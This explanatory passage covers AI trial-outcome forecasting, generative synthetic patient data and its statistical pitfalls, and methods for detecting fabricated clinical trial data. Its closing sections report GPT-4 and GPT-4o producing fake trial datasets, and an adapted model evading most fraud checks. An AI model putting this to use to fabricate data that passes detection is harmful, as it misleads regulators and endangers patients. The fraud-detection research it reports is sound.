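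BioinvestGPT's most striking correct forecast was for del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy. Novartis's chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year, but BioinvestGPT forecast an insignificant benefit, and the trial failed. It also correctly predicted a failed trial for Novo Nordisk's heart drug ziltivekimab, a weak benefit from the heart drug Wainua, and success for a melanoma vaccine and a pneumococcal vaccine. It wrongly predicted success for pelacarsen, another Novartis drug, which lowers a cholesterol carrier called lipoprotein(a) but did not reduce the risk of a major heart attack or stroke.

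Someone who tossed a coin for each trial would do at least as well about 11% of the time. Six tosses have 64 possible sequences of right and wrong answers. Six of these contain exactly five right answers and one contains six:

$$P(\text{at least 5 of 6}) = \frac{6 + 1}{2^6} = \frac{7}{64} \approx 0.11$$

If ten companies each guessed the results of six trials, with a 50% chance of being right each time, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of them got five or more right, and that company would be the one likely to publicize its record. Six trials are also too few to estimate BioinvestGPT's true success rate precisely. With five correct predictions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to almost 100%.

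A coin flip is also a low baseline. Predicting failure every time would have been correct for four of these six trials if Wainua's weak benefit counts as a failure, or three if it counts as a success. A proper test therefore needs a definition of success for each trial, written down before the result is known.

BioinvestGPT deserves credit for disclosing its forecasts in advance, which many forecasters avoid. It has since given the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Industri* its predictions for 10 trials by AstraZeneca, Novo Nordisk and other Nordic companies, according to Puls Biznesu's *Kasandryczne prognozy dla AstraZeneki i Novo Nordisku. AI przewiduje niepowodzenie badań* (2026). A more convincing validation would cover every trial in a group someone else had chosen, such as all the large heart-drug trials due to report in the next two years. An independent body would hold the forecasts so that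 the company could not quietly drop those that proved wrong.

The forecasts should also be probabilities. A common way to score them is to square the difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A forecaster who gave pelacarsen a 90% chance would have scored 0.81, and one who gave it 60% would have scored 0.36. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25 per trial, so a useful forecaster has to average less than that.

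Even this would not show that the virtual patients contribute anything. Most drugs in large trials have already been tested in smaller ones, and an analyst could make reasonable forecasts from those results and the record of similar drugs. The company should have to show that its simulation predicts better than such an analyst. If the analyst is right 60% of the time and the simulation 70%, it would take about 180 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

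After the pelacarsen result, co-founder Bragi Lovetrue told Beasley that "we got the mechanism wrong", because the simulation had ignored inherited differences in the size of the lipoprotein. That may well be the reason, but explanations are easy to find after a mistake, and it will take new trials to show whether the corrected model predicts better.

BioinvestGPT predicted that Biogen's litifilimab would fail in two large lupus trials and that Takeda's zasocitinib would fail in Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, with results expected before the end of 2026. Both manufacturers were sceptical. Diana Gallagher of Biogen said that regulators have approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so an algorithm that learns from past trials could be prone to predicting failure. Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, did not think AI was close to making definitive predictions.

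Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of QuantHealth, which also simulates trials, accepts that human trials will always be necessary, but asks whether it is still ethical to enrol patients in a trial that will most likely fail. Beca expects the answer to be no within a few years. The argument has force because patients in such a trial accept risks and inconvenience for a drug that will probably not help them. But if companies cancel trials because of a forecast, they will never learn which of the cancelled drugs would have worked. The forecaster's record would then cover only the trials that went ahead and leave out the forecaster's most harmful mistakes.

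## Patient records produced by generative models

A generative model trained on a table of real patients can produce new patient records without any equations for the heart or blood vessels. Hospitals can share a generated table when privacy rules stop them from releasing the original. Some researchers also want to add generated patients to trials that recruited too few real ones. This use is much harder to justify, because a model trained only on the trial's own patients can't supply information about anyone else.

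### How a model writes a patient

A common method called sequential synthesis uses decision trees to fill in a row one column at a time. Suppose a company has records of 100 untreated patients, with columns for sex, age, and blood pressure at entry and at six months.

To create row 37, the program first picks a sex at random from the real column, in this case female. It then picks an age from among the real women, say 61. For the entry reading, it builds a decision tree, which splits the real patients by sex and age into groups with similar readings. The new row falls into a group of 14 women over 55, and the program picks one of their entry readings, 152. The last tree, for the six-month reading, splits the patients by sex, age and entry reading. The new row falls into a group of six patients, whose six-month readings were 139, 144, 146, 149, 153 and 158, and the program picks 149.

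Every number in the row came from a real patient, but the numbers probably came from different patients. The group size is a compromise. The program would copy real people if it used groups of one, but groups of 50 would mix very different patients and weaken the link between the two readings.

The other main methods use neural networks and produce the whole row together or as a sequence:

- A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. One turns random numbers into rows, and the other estimates whether each row it receives is real or generated. Training continues until the second network can no longer tell them apart. CTGAN is a widely used version for tables.
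- A variational autoencoder compresses each real row into a few numbers and reconstructs the row from them. After training, the developer feeds in new random values and gets new rows. The usual version for tables is TVAE.
- A diffusion model trains on real rows to which the developer has added random noise. It learns to remove the noise in small steps, so it can start from pure noise and arrive at a plausible row.
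- A language model treats the row as text, such as "woman, 61, entry 152", and continues it with a likely next value. Its training text includes a lot of medicine, so it can add knowledge from outside the table, and errors too.

*Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare* reviewed 37 studies. GANs were the most common choice of model, followed by autoencoders. The real tables in those studies ranged from 18 patients to more than 230,000.

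### Fidelity, utility and privacy

*Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* (Baschet, Marque and colleagues, 2026) calls for every cardiology study that uses synthetic data to report three kinds of test.

Fidelity is how closely the generated table's distributions match the real ones. One measure is the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

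$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}}$$

Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of real and generated patients in category *i*. If 30% of the real patients but only 20% of the generated ones have severe disease, *H* is 0.08.

Utility means that an analysis gives the same answer on the real and generated tables. Researchers often measure it by how far the two confidence intervals overlap. If the interval for a drug's benefit is 5 to 9 mmHg in the real data and 6 to 10 mmHg in the generated data, the overlap is 75%. For prediction models, they train the model on generated patients and test it on real ones.

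A generated table is private if no one can use it to learn about a real person. In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a person's details and tries to find out whether that person was in the training data. If everyone in the training data had HIV, learning that someone was included reveals their diagnosis. In a simple version, the attacker finds the generated row closest to the person's details and guesses "yes" if it is very close. A tester can try this on 100 people, half of whom were in the training data. Blind guessing gives about 50 correct answers, so 80 correct answers would mean the table reveals information about who was in the training data.

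Good fidelity does not guarantee utility. In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023) simulated data on patients' age, disease stage, a biomarker, therapy and death. They tuned CTGAN to match the distribution of each column. In the tables it generated, the effect of therapy on death almost disappeared, even when the model was trained on 5,000 patients.

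Privacy conflicts with fidelity and utility. An exact copy of the real table would have perfect fidelity and utility but no privacy, while a table of random numbers would be completely private but neither faithful nor useful. *Synthetic Data in Healthcare and Drug Development* warns that a generative model can also memorise real patients' records and output them as synthetic ones.

Even a synthetic table that copies no patient's record can expose people if it is accurate enough. Suppose a generated table reliably gives the number of HIV patients at a clinic, and also the number excluding 61-year-old women from one village. If the village has only one such woman and the two counts differ by one, anyone can tell that she has HIV. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) explains the general result, called the fundamental law of information recovery. An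 attacker can reconstruct the original records from any release that can be used to answer too many questions too accurately, whether or not its rows are synthetic.

Differential privacy lets the data holder choose the compromise between privacy and accuracy. It adds enough random noise that the output would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, after finding that attackers could reconstruct people's answers from the 2010 results. The bureau first decided which statistics had to stay accurate, such as the population counts for drawing electoral districts. Kulynych and colleagues think generated tables suit narrow purposes like this. They consider such tables unsuitable for the planned European Health Data Space when researchers need reliable answers, because nobody knows in advance what those researchers will ask.

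*Privacy-by-Design Approach to Generate Two Virtual Clinical Trials for Multiple Sclerosis* describes 1,080 synthetic tables generated from each of two finished trials, which had 865 and 1,516 patients. The team repeated the published analyses on the tables and checked whether each effect had the same direction and statistical significance and fell within the published confidence interval. The primary results passed these checks in 72.5% of the tables for one trial and 80.8% for the other. Protection against membership inference was the hardest privacy measure to achieve.

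The team chose one table per trial for public release, aiming for the best balance of privacy and utility. Anyone who repeats the main analysis on these tables should get the published answer, because that was one of the team's selection criteria. Using the tables to answer a new question is riskier, because utility varied across columns and results.

### The JMIR study of patients who match nobody

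Generated tables may also include patients who could not exist, such as a woman with prostate cancer. Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues carried out a large study of such records in *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in 2025. They treated each of 12 health datasets, including hospital discharges, births and intensive care admissions, as a complete population. They varied the columns to make 6,354 training tables of 10,000 patients each, then trained seven kinds of generator on every table. They counted a generated record as a "hallucination" if it had no exact match in the population.

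In the median generated table, 99.1% of records were hallucinations. The definition covers any record with no match in the population, so it includes ordinary people as well as impossible ones. Ten columns with ten possible values each allow 10 billion different rows, and nearly all of them would have no match in a population of one million. A real patient from the next province would probably have no match either. Tables with more columns, or more possible values per column, had more hallucinations, which is consistent with this explanation.

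Pilgram and colleagues then trained models to predict outcomes from the generated records and tested them on 10,000 real patients. The hallucination rate hardly affected the models' performance. At most, the AUC fell by 0.0002 for each percentage point of hallucinations, or 0.02 if the rate rose from zero to 100%. This analysis used only about a fifth of the trained generators, because the rate did not vary enough in the other populations.

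The generated tables were still often worse than the real ones. With LightGBM, one kind of prediction model, the AUC typically fell by more than 0.1 in seven of the 12 populations. For hospital discharges in California, it fell from 0.810 to 0.666. With a small neural network, the AUC usually fell by less than 0.04. Counting unmatched records does not detect the cause of these losses. A data holder should still remove impossible patients, if only because doctors who find one will stop trusting the rest.

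Khaled El Emam, the senior researcher, then held shares in Aetion, which supplied one of the seven generators. The team also cautions that trials may be more sensitive than prediction models, for example if a company uses propensity scores to match generated controls to treated patients.

### Why 1,000 generated records are not 1,000 patients

A trial has to estimate an average effect and how uncertain it is. Generated records distort the uncertainty even if they are perfectly realistic.

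Suppose a company has 100 treated patients and 100 real controls, and individual changes in blood pressure have a standard deviation *s* of 12 mmHg. It trains a model on the controls, generates 1,000 new ones and uses them as the control group. Assume the model reproduces the average and spread of the 100 real controls exactly.

The average of the generated records can still be wrong for two reasons. The 100 real controls may differ by chance from untreated patients in general, and the model will reproduce that difference. With *n* real controls, this contributes a variance of *s*²/*n*. The *m* generated records may also differ by chance from the model's own average, which contributes *s*²/*m*. These errors are independent, so their variances add up:

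$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y_{\text{syn}}) = \frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{s^2}{m}$$

An analyst who treats the generated records as patients counts only *s*²/*m*. The treated group adds *s*²/100 in every case.

| Control group | Variance of the drug's estimated effect | Standard error (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real controls | *s*²/100 + *s*²/100 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 generated controls, as the analyst counts them | *s*²/100 + *s*²/1,000 | 1.26 |
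| 1,000 generated controls, correctly counted | *s*²/100 + *s*²/100 + *s*²/1,000 | 1.74 |

The analyst will call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 × 1.26, or 2.47 mmHg. That is only 1.42 times the correct standard error, so a drug that does nothing would produce a difference at least that large about 16% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The correct standard error is also slightly larger than it was with the 100 real controls, so the company has lost precision.

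Keeping the 100 real controls and adding 900 generated ones gives almost the same false-positive rate. Generating a million controls raises it only to about 17%, because the treated patients are still real. If the company used generated patients to expand both groups from 100 to 1,000, the rate would be about 55%.

Decruyenaere and colleagues' results agree with this formula when its assumptions hold. They drew 200 samples of 5,000 people from a census dataset and generated 5,000 records from each sample. With *m* equal to *n*, the formula implies that a 95% confidence interval for an average contains the true value 83.4% of the time. For average age, the figure was 83.5% with Synthpop, a program that generated ages by resampling the real ones.

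With CTGAN it was 12%. The average of the data a neural network generates doesn't exactly match the average of its training data, because developers tune the network to imitate the table as a whole. This error shrinks more slowly than ordinary sampling error as the training data grow. As a result, the naive standard error for average age in the simulations was 46% too small when CTGAN was trained on 50 people and 79% too small when it was trained on 5,000.

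### Corrections and their limits

The simplest correction is to multiply the naive standard error of the generated average by √(1 + *m*/*n*), where *m* is the number of generated records and *n* is the number of real patients behind them. With 1,000 records generated from 100 patients, the factor is about 3.3. Analysts can apply the correction to a single table, but they have to know *n*. In the census example, the correction raised Synthpop's success rate for average age to 95%, but CTGAN's only to 13%. Even Synthpop reached only 87% for the effect of age on income.

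Other corrections combine the results from several generated tables, in a similar way to multiple imputation. For wholly generated tables, the standard rule is

$$T = \left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)B - W$$

where *k* is the number of tables, and *B* and *W* are again the variances between and within tables. Here too, the program has to vary the model's parameters before it generates each table. *B* then includes both sources of error, *s*²/*n* and *s*²/*m*, and subtracting *W* removes the second. With ten tables of 1,000 controls, *B* would be about 1.58 and *W* 0.14, giving a standard error of 1.26 mmHg for the control average. With unlimited tables it would fall to 1.20, exactly the figure for the 100 real controls.

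El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2024) tested how well regression results from three real datasets could be reproduced using synthetic tables generated from them, in *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data*. According to the summary in *Synthetic health data in Canada*, combining at least ten tables helped considerably, but making the tables larger added little.

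The rule fails if the company trains a neural network once and draws all ten tables from it. The tables then differ only because of random sampling, so *B* is about 0.14 and the formula gives a standard error of 0.12 mmHg, a tenth of the correct one.

Debiasing corrects the generated records themselves. In *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models*, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2024) generate a very large table, compare its average with that of the real data and shift every generated record by the difference. If blood pressure fell by an average of 3.0 mmHg in the real controls and 4.1 mmHg in a million generated ones, they subtract 1.1 mmHg from each generated control's fall. The √(1 + *m*/*n*) correction then works for the average. Regression coefficients need a more complicated shift.

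They tried this on the International Stroke Trial, treating its 19,285 complete records as the whole population. In that population, aspirin lowered the risk of death by 0.9 percentage points. They repeatedly drew 500 patients, generated 500 records from them and estimated aspirin's effect. In the first 15 repetitions, seven of the confidence intervals from ordinary generated data missed the true effect, even with the corrected standard error, while none missed it after debiasing.

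The data holder must know which analysis people will run, because a synthetic table with the correct average age may still give the wrong estimate of age's effect on death. In a separate simulation, the corrected intervals for a treatment effect estimated from CTGAN's synthetic data were still too narrow. The tests also used tables with only a few columns.

Newer methods account for the generator's errors when combining real and generated records. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (Byun, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents an estimator for studies such as surveys, where a language model might supply extra responses. The estimator can gain precision when errors in the generated data help predict errors in the real data. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) extends control of a chosen error rate to many kinds of analysis.

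*Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) considers how many synthetic records to add and how much weight to give each. Suppose a company adds 900 controls from an outside model to its 100 real ones and counts each added control as a tenth of a patient. The standard error of the control average falls from 1.20 to 0.66 mmHg. But if the model is wrong by 5 mmHg, the average is wrong by 2.4 mmHg. The company can't choose a sensible weight without evidence of how large the model's error tends to be.

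*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) gets evidence of a generator's accuracy from past tasks with known answers. For example, a company could measure the generator's errors in 30 finished trials and widen the confidence interval for a new trial accordingly. This works only if the new trial resembles the old ones, and the paper's real-data experiments cover opinion surveys and AI evaluation, not clinical trials.

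### Topping up trials that recruited too few people

Between 20% and 50% of adult cancer trials are never completed or miss their recruitment target, according to El Kababji, Mitsakakis, El Emam and colleagues (2025) in *Augmenting Insufficiently Accruing Oncology Clinical Trials Using Generative Models*. Patients in such a trial may have endured side effects for an inconclusive result. The researchers wanted to know whether generated patients could make up for the missing recruits.

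In one study, researchers took nine completed trials, mostly in breast cancer, and removed the last 10% to 50% of patients. They trained four kinds of generator on the rest, replaced the missing patients with generated ones and repeated the published analyses. Sequential synthesis performed best. With up to 40% of patients replaced, its results matched the published ones in direction and statistical significance in 88% to 100% of the analyses, and every estimate fell within the original confidence interval.

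These figures are less impressive than they look because only one of the trials had a statistically significant result, and an inconclusive trial usually stays inconclusive with fewer patients. Even with half the patients missing and not replaced, seven of the nine analyses that could be compared led to the same conclusion, and every estimate fell within the original interval.

The exception was a trial of olanzapine with 218 patients. Its significant result was preserved when up to 40% of the patients were replaced with ones generated by sequential synthesis. Replacing patients with random copies of those who remained also preserved the result, up to 30%. Copied patients add no new information, so preserving the result does not show that generated patients add any.

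El Kababji and colleagues combined ten tables for each analysis, but they trained the generator only once and used a rule for partly synthetic data, normally *T* = *W* + *B*/*k*. Suppose a company needs 100 patients in each group, but recruits 60 and generates the other 40. With a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, this rule gives a standard error of about 1.22 for each group's average. The correct figure is about 1.57, so even a perfect generator would lead to about 13% false positives. Proper multiple imputation would vary the model between tables. With many tables, the variance of each group's average would then be 12²/60 = 2.40, the same as from the 60 real patients alone.

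Trials with more precise results provide a harsher test. In *Evaluating virtual-control-augmented trials for reproducing treatment effects from original RCTs*, Fernandes, Porcher and colleagues (2025) used two stroke trials with 19,435 and 3,035 patients. They kept the treated group and the first 10% or 50% of controls, then generated the remaining controls with CTGAN or TVAE.

In the larger trial, the real difference in death or dependency was −1.2 percentage points. It became +0.4 when CTGAN completed the control group from 10% of the controls, and −2.1 when it used 50%. Neither original trial had found a significant effect, but every version completed from the first 50% of controls did. The team then repeated the procedure with 1,000 random selections of controls. In the worst scenario, 64% of the results were significant, some in favour of the treatment and some against it.

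Fernandes and colleagues point out that both original results were close to significance, so small changes could make them significant. The 64% is therefore a poor guide to other trials. But a company would be most tempted to add generated patients when its result is close to significance.

Better generators can still produce data that distort a trial's statistical results. Chassat, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Valid Generative Clinical Trial Data with Survival Endpoints*, built an autoencoder for survival times and tested it on simulated data and data from four large trials in cancer and HIV. It outperformed GANs on fidelity, utility and privacy, but all the models gave the wrong rate of false positives and the wrong chance of detecting a real effect. Selecting among the generated control groups afterwards improved both rates but did not fully correct them.

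The researchers in these studies could compare the generated result with the full trial. Kulynych and colleagues point out that a company whose trial has actually stopped early can't make that comparison. It can rely only on a method with a mathematical guarantee. They recommend approaches such as prediction-powered inference, in which real controls correct the model's predictions.

A generator trained on 5,000 patients from earlier trials would add new information. But its records would have the weaknesses of an external control arm, such as differences caused by changes in standard care since those trials, and an inspector could not trace any of them to a clinic note. The company would usually do better to analyse the 5,000 real records, or use them to predict outcomes for patients in a randomised trial.

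### Where generated records are useful

The strongest argument for generated records is that real ones are hard to obtain. El Kababji and colleagues needed about two years to access the data from their nine trials. A hospital could instead give outside researchers a generated table within weeks. *Next-generation synthetic trials in hematology with generative artificial intelligence* argues that such records are hard to trace back to patients and could make it easier to share data on blood cancers. The hospital still has to test the table for privacy risks, since some generators memorise real patients' records.

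Software developers need tables with realistic columns, missing values and awkward dates, but they rarely need the data to show a drug's correct effect. If a generated table crashes a program, the fault is real whether or not the patients are. Baschet and colleagues cite a cardiovascular data platform whose set-up time fell from 18 months to one month with synthetic data, although they note that systematic evidence of such time savings is limited.

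Generated records can also help researchers plan a study. *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* compared real and synthetic results for five hospital studies and found that the synthetic data gave reasonably accurate estimates. A researcher could use such estimates to decide whether a question is worth pursuing, then run the final analysis on the real data. Similarly, El Kababji and colleagues suggest that when a trial is struggling to recruit, a promising result with generated patients might justify funding more recruitment. Under M15, the model would probably have less influence in that decision than if the same result were used to support approval, but a falsely promising result would still waste money and expose more people to an ineffective drug.

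Researchers most want extra patients when they study rare diseases, but that is also when generators have the least data to learn from. The sequential synthesis software in the cancer study needed at least 50 patients to train on, so it failed on the smallest trial. Generated cases can still help train a program to recognise a rare heart rhythm, because its developers can test it on real recordings. *Can Synthetic Data Allow for Smaller Sample Sizes in Chronic Urticaria Research?* argues for using generated patients in trials too, because researchers struggle to recruit some patients with this skin disease, including the elderly and those with other illnesses. But if a trial includes only three elderly patients, 300 generated ones will mostly repeat what happened to those three.

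## Fabricated trial data and how it is detected

A company that discloses adding generated patients to its trial can show a regulator the model that produced them. Someone who presents invented patients as real hides where the data came from, so an editor or regulator has to look for signs of fabrication in the data.

### How many trials contain false data

In the best-known count of trials with false data, John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, checked all 526 randomised trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports that 14% contained false data. The share was far higher among trials for which he had patient-level records.

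| Trials | Number | False data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient-level records | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without them | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

The journal did not choose the 153 trials at random. At first it asked for records only when something about a trial looked wrong. From early 2019 it routinely asked for the records of trials from the seven countries that submitted the most, including China, India, Egypt and Japan. After that change, 59 of 137 spreadsheets (43%) contained false data, so suspicion alone doesn't explain the overall rate of 44%. But most of those spreadsheets came from the seven countries, so the rate may not hold elsewhere.

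The 44% figure is also not a rate of fabrication, because Carlisle counted copied tables, impossible values and wrong calculations as false data whether or not the researchers knew about them. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought it was so flawed that a journal would have retracted it, and he attributed such flaws to lying or incompetence. He says that this label is his opinion.

Newer estimates come from people who review published trials. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* cites a team that applied a trustworthiness checklist to 374 trials in 18 reviews of pregnancy and childbirth research, and judged that 95 of the trials (25%) should be excluded. An update of the international guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome left out 45% of eligible trials for similar reasons. A trial can fail such a checklist without containing false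 data, for instance because nobody registered it in advance.

By contrast, people who monitor large trials for drug companies say that, in their experience, outright fraud is rare but sloppiness and poor training are common. Both accounts may be right, because they concern different trials. Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, found that every problematic trial was a single-centre trial, with no other hospital's figures available for comparison. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how common deliberate fabrication alone is.

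### The Second European Stroke Prevention Study

One of the few frauds that researchers have described in detail took place in the Second European Stroke Prevention Study, a trial of the anti-clotting drugs aspirin and dipyridamole. Between 1989 and 1995, the trial assigned 7,040 people who had recently had a stroke or a brief warning attack to aspirin, dipyridamole, both or neither. It had 60 centres in 13 countries, and one of them, centre 2013, enrolled 438 patients.

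When the results appeared, Rosendaal and Algra (1997) asked in *Dipyridamole and acetylsalicylic acid in the secondary prevention of stroke* about a large group of patients left out of the analysis. The study's leaders replied that centre 2013 had only one neurologist but had recruited remarkably fast. It had also recorded consultations at weekends and during the neurologist's holiday.

Statisticians examined the centre's data in June 1992 and found that the blood-pressure readings and the number of capsules patients returned varied far too little. Blood tests a year later were conclusive. Every sample contained both drugs, although only about a quarter of the patients should have been taking both, and some levels were impossible at the prescribed doses. The samples were mixtures of blood from a few people. The investigator was eventually convicted.

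*Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021) reports that most of the 438 patients were real people with the right disease who never received the trial drugs. Early accounts had described the 438 as invented. An inspector who checked only whether the patients existed would have confirmed that most of them did.

De Viron and colleagues investigated whether software could have caught the centre sooner. Their program used 838 statistical tests to compare each of the 60 centres with the rest, then combined the results into one score for each centre. At a score of 1.3, the probability that chance alone would make a centre look this unusual is 5%, and each further point divides that probability by ten. The analysts did not know which centre was fraudulent or what it had done.

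The program flagged five centres. An honest centre whose patients were older and sicker than average had the highest score, 5.0, and Centre 2013 came second with 4.14. The other three scored below 2. Their flags are not surprising, since a 5% threshold should flag about three of 60 honest centres by chance.

The program would have flagged centre 2013 using only the data available in May 1991, 13 months before the statisticians' assessment, when the centre had enrolled 205 patients, fewer than half its final total. This was a favourable test, because the study team had already cleaned up the database. Five of the seven researchers also worked for or owned shares in CluePoints, which sells the software. But Van den Bor, Vaessen and colleagues independently picked out the same centre in *A computationally simple central monitoring procedure*, with a simpler method that used only the measurements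 from patients' first visits.

Excluding the centre hardly changed the trial's result. Data made up without favouring either group usually make a drug look slightly less effective than it is. Someone who fabricates data to get a particular result can distort the findings much more.

### What the checks assume

Most statistical checks rest on the idea that people are bad at inventing realistic data. A person can easily make up one believable blood pressure, but it is much harder to make up 100 that also fit the patients' ages, weights and later readings.

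Last digits are the simplest example. In a trial with a wide range of ages, roughly equal numbers of patients should have ages ending in each digit from 0 to 9, so about 20 of 100 ages should end in 7 or 8. Suppose 40 do. The standard deviation of the count is

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = 4$$

and the excess of 20 is therefore five standard deviations. For a pair of digits chosen in advance, this would happen by chance in about one honest column in 280,000.

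However, the editor did not choose 7 and 8 in advance. Any of the 45 possible pairs would have looked just as suspicious, so the chance of such a result is about one in 6,000. An editor who checks 20 columns in each of 300 trials should expect to see one even if every trial is honest. The test also assumes that nobody rounded the numbers. Many nurses round blood pressure to the nearest 10, so a column of readings ending in zero may come from rounding in a busy clinic rather than fabrication.

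Benford's law concerns first digits. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, the share that begin with the digit *d* is

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many datasets start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. The law might suit measurements of virus in patients' blood, which can range from dozens of copies to millions. It is useless for adults' systolic blood pressure, because nearly every honest reading starts with 1.

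Carlisle's most productive check was to look for repetition. He coloured the cells of each spreadsheet by value and plotted the columns in the order the researchers had supplied. One spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns, and the copied blocks became obvious only when he sorted it by age, height and weight. By then the journal had published the trial, after five rounds of revision. In another trial, the researchers reported 32 counts of patients, such as 26 out of 100, and all 32 were even, as they would be if every patient had been copied once. If the counts were independent, the chance of that would be one in 2³², or about one in four billion.

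Repeated rows are suspicious only if the table is detailed enough. If the columns give only sex, age group and smoking status, many real patients will have identical rows.

Dates can also reveal fabrication, as they did at centre 2013. A first visit on a Sunday is odd at a clinic that closes at weekends but normal in an emergency department, so whoever checks the dates has to know how the site works.

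Other checks examine several columns together. Tall people tend to weigh more, and people who see poorly before an operation often see less well afterwards. Someone who invents each column separately will lose these connections. People who invent patients also tend to keep their values close to the average, and *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials* shows a program picking out two faked patients on that basis. Few real people are average in everything. If ten measurements were unrelated, only about one patient in a million would be in the middle quarter of patients on all ten. Real measurements are related, so the true figure is higher, and the program has to allow for that.

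### Baseline groups that are too alike or too different

Random assignment allows a further check, which needs only the summary table in a published paper. The two groups should differ a little in age, weight and so on, but not by much. Carlisle's method calculates a p-value for the difference in each characteristic and combines them. Suppose a trial reports seven characteristics, and on each of them the groups are closer than they would be in 90% of honest trials. No single similarity is remarkable. The usual way to combine them is to convert each one to a standard normal score, here 1.28, and divide the total by the square root of the number of characteristics:

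$$Z = \frac{7 \times 1.28}{\sqrt{7}} = 3.39$$

Groups that similar should occur in about one trial in 2,900.

In 2012 Carlisle used this approach to expose fraud in one researcher's trials, and the investigation that followed led to 172 retractions. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026) applied it more broadly, to 568 trials from all fields of medicine that entered PubMed in February 2022. The groups were suspiciously alike or different in 26.2% of the trials, far above the 10% expected by chance.

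Some of these trials probably just contain a mislabelled column. The standard deviation describes how much patients vary, while the standard error describes the uncertainty of their average. In a group of 100, the standard error is ten times smaller. If a paper labels one as the other, ordinary groups can look very different. Allowing for such mistakes reduced the 26.2% to 20.6%.

The method also assumes that the characteristics are unrelated. But if one group happens to be heavier, its members will probably also have larger waists and higher blood pressure, and the method counts the same chance difference three times. Klang and Olsson repeated their analysis with different assumptions about how strongly the characteristics correlate.

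| Assumed correlation | Groups too alike | Groups too different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| None | 7.9% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| 0.2 | 6.0% | 16.9% | 22.9% |
| 0.4 | 3.3% | 13.7% | 17.1% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 8.1% | 9.2% |

A correlation of 0.8 between every pair of characteristics is unrealistic, so correlation probably doesn't explain all the suspicious trials. But the share of trials that look suspicious depends heavily on these correlations, which papers rarely report.

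The method also misses many trials with false data. Of the 73 trials in which Carlisle found false data, 61 had a combined p-value above 0.01, the threshold the *New England Journal of Medicine* has used to start an investigation. An editor who asked for patient-level records only when the baseline table looked suspicious would have missed most of them.

### GPT-4's fake eye trial

In November 2023, Italian eye surgeons reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had used GPT-4 to make up clinical trial data, to show how quickly someone could do it. The dataset compared two kinds of corneal transplant for keratoconus, a disease that thins the front of the eye. One operation replaces the whole cornea, and the other leaves its innermost layer in place. The surgeons told GPT-4 which operation should have better results, and it produced data for 300 invented patients whose sight and eye scans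 were better after the partial transplant. In a real trial with 77 participants, the two operations had given similar results for up to two years.

The journal *Nature* asked the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and a colleague, Zewen Lu, to examine the data. AiScholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023) reports what they found. Many patients had a name that didn't match their recorded sex. Too many ages ended in 7 or 8. Patients' eyesight before the operation didn't correlate with their eyesight afterwards, and neither did their scan results. But the digits in the scan results looked normal.

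GPT-4 therefore made much the same mistakes as a careless person would. Wilkinson warned at the time that better AI might soon get past such checks.

### Tests of newer AI-made data

Some of the same surgeons tested this in November 2024 with a later model, GPT-4o. They had it produce 12 datasets for three imaginary eye studies and ran 304 statistical tests on them (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*). Of these tests, 103 (34%) found signs of fabrication. These included 12 cases each of mismatched names, first visits at weekends and measurements with almost no correlation, and nine cases of wrongly calculated ages.

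The team then produced 12 more datasets with a version of the model adapted to avoid such flaws. This time only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found anything suspicious, and four of the 12 datasets passed as authentic. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 15 would flag genuine data. The improved datasets would therefore be hard to tell from real ones by the number of flags alone, although eight still had some suspicious feature, such as an oddly shaped distribution. AI models have become far more capable since then, so these results probably understate the problem now.

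People also do poorly at telling synthetic records from real ones. *Patient-Zero* (2025) presents a system for writing synthetic patient records and reports a test in which senior doctors judged whether a human or a machine had written each record. They attributed 75% of the real records and 60.7% of the synthetic ones to a human. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The doctors tended to trust complete, logical records and attribute messy ones to AI. Real clinic notes are often messy, so the doctors mistook a quarter of the real records for synthetic ones.

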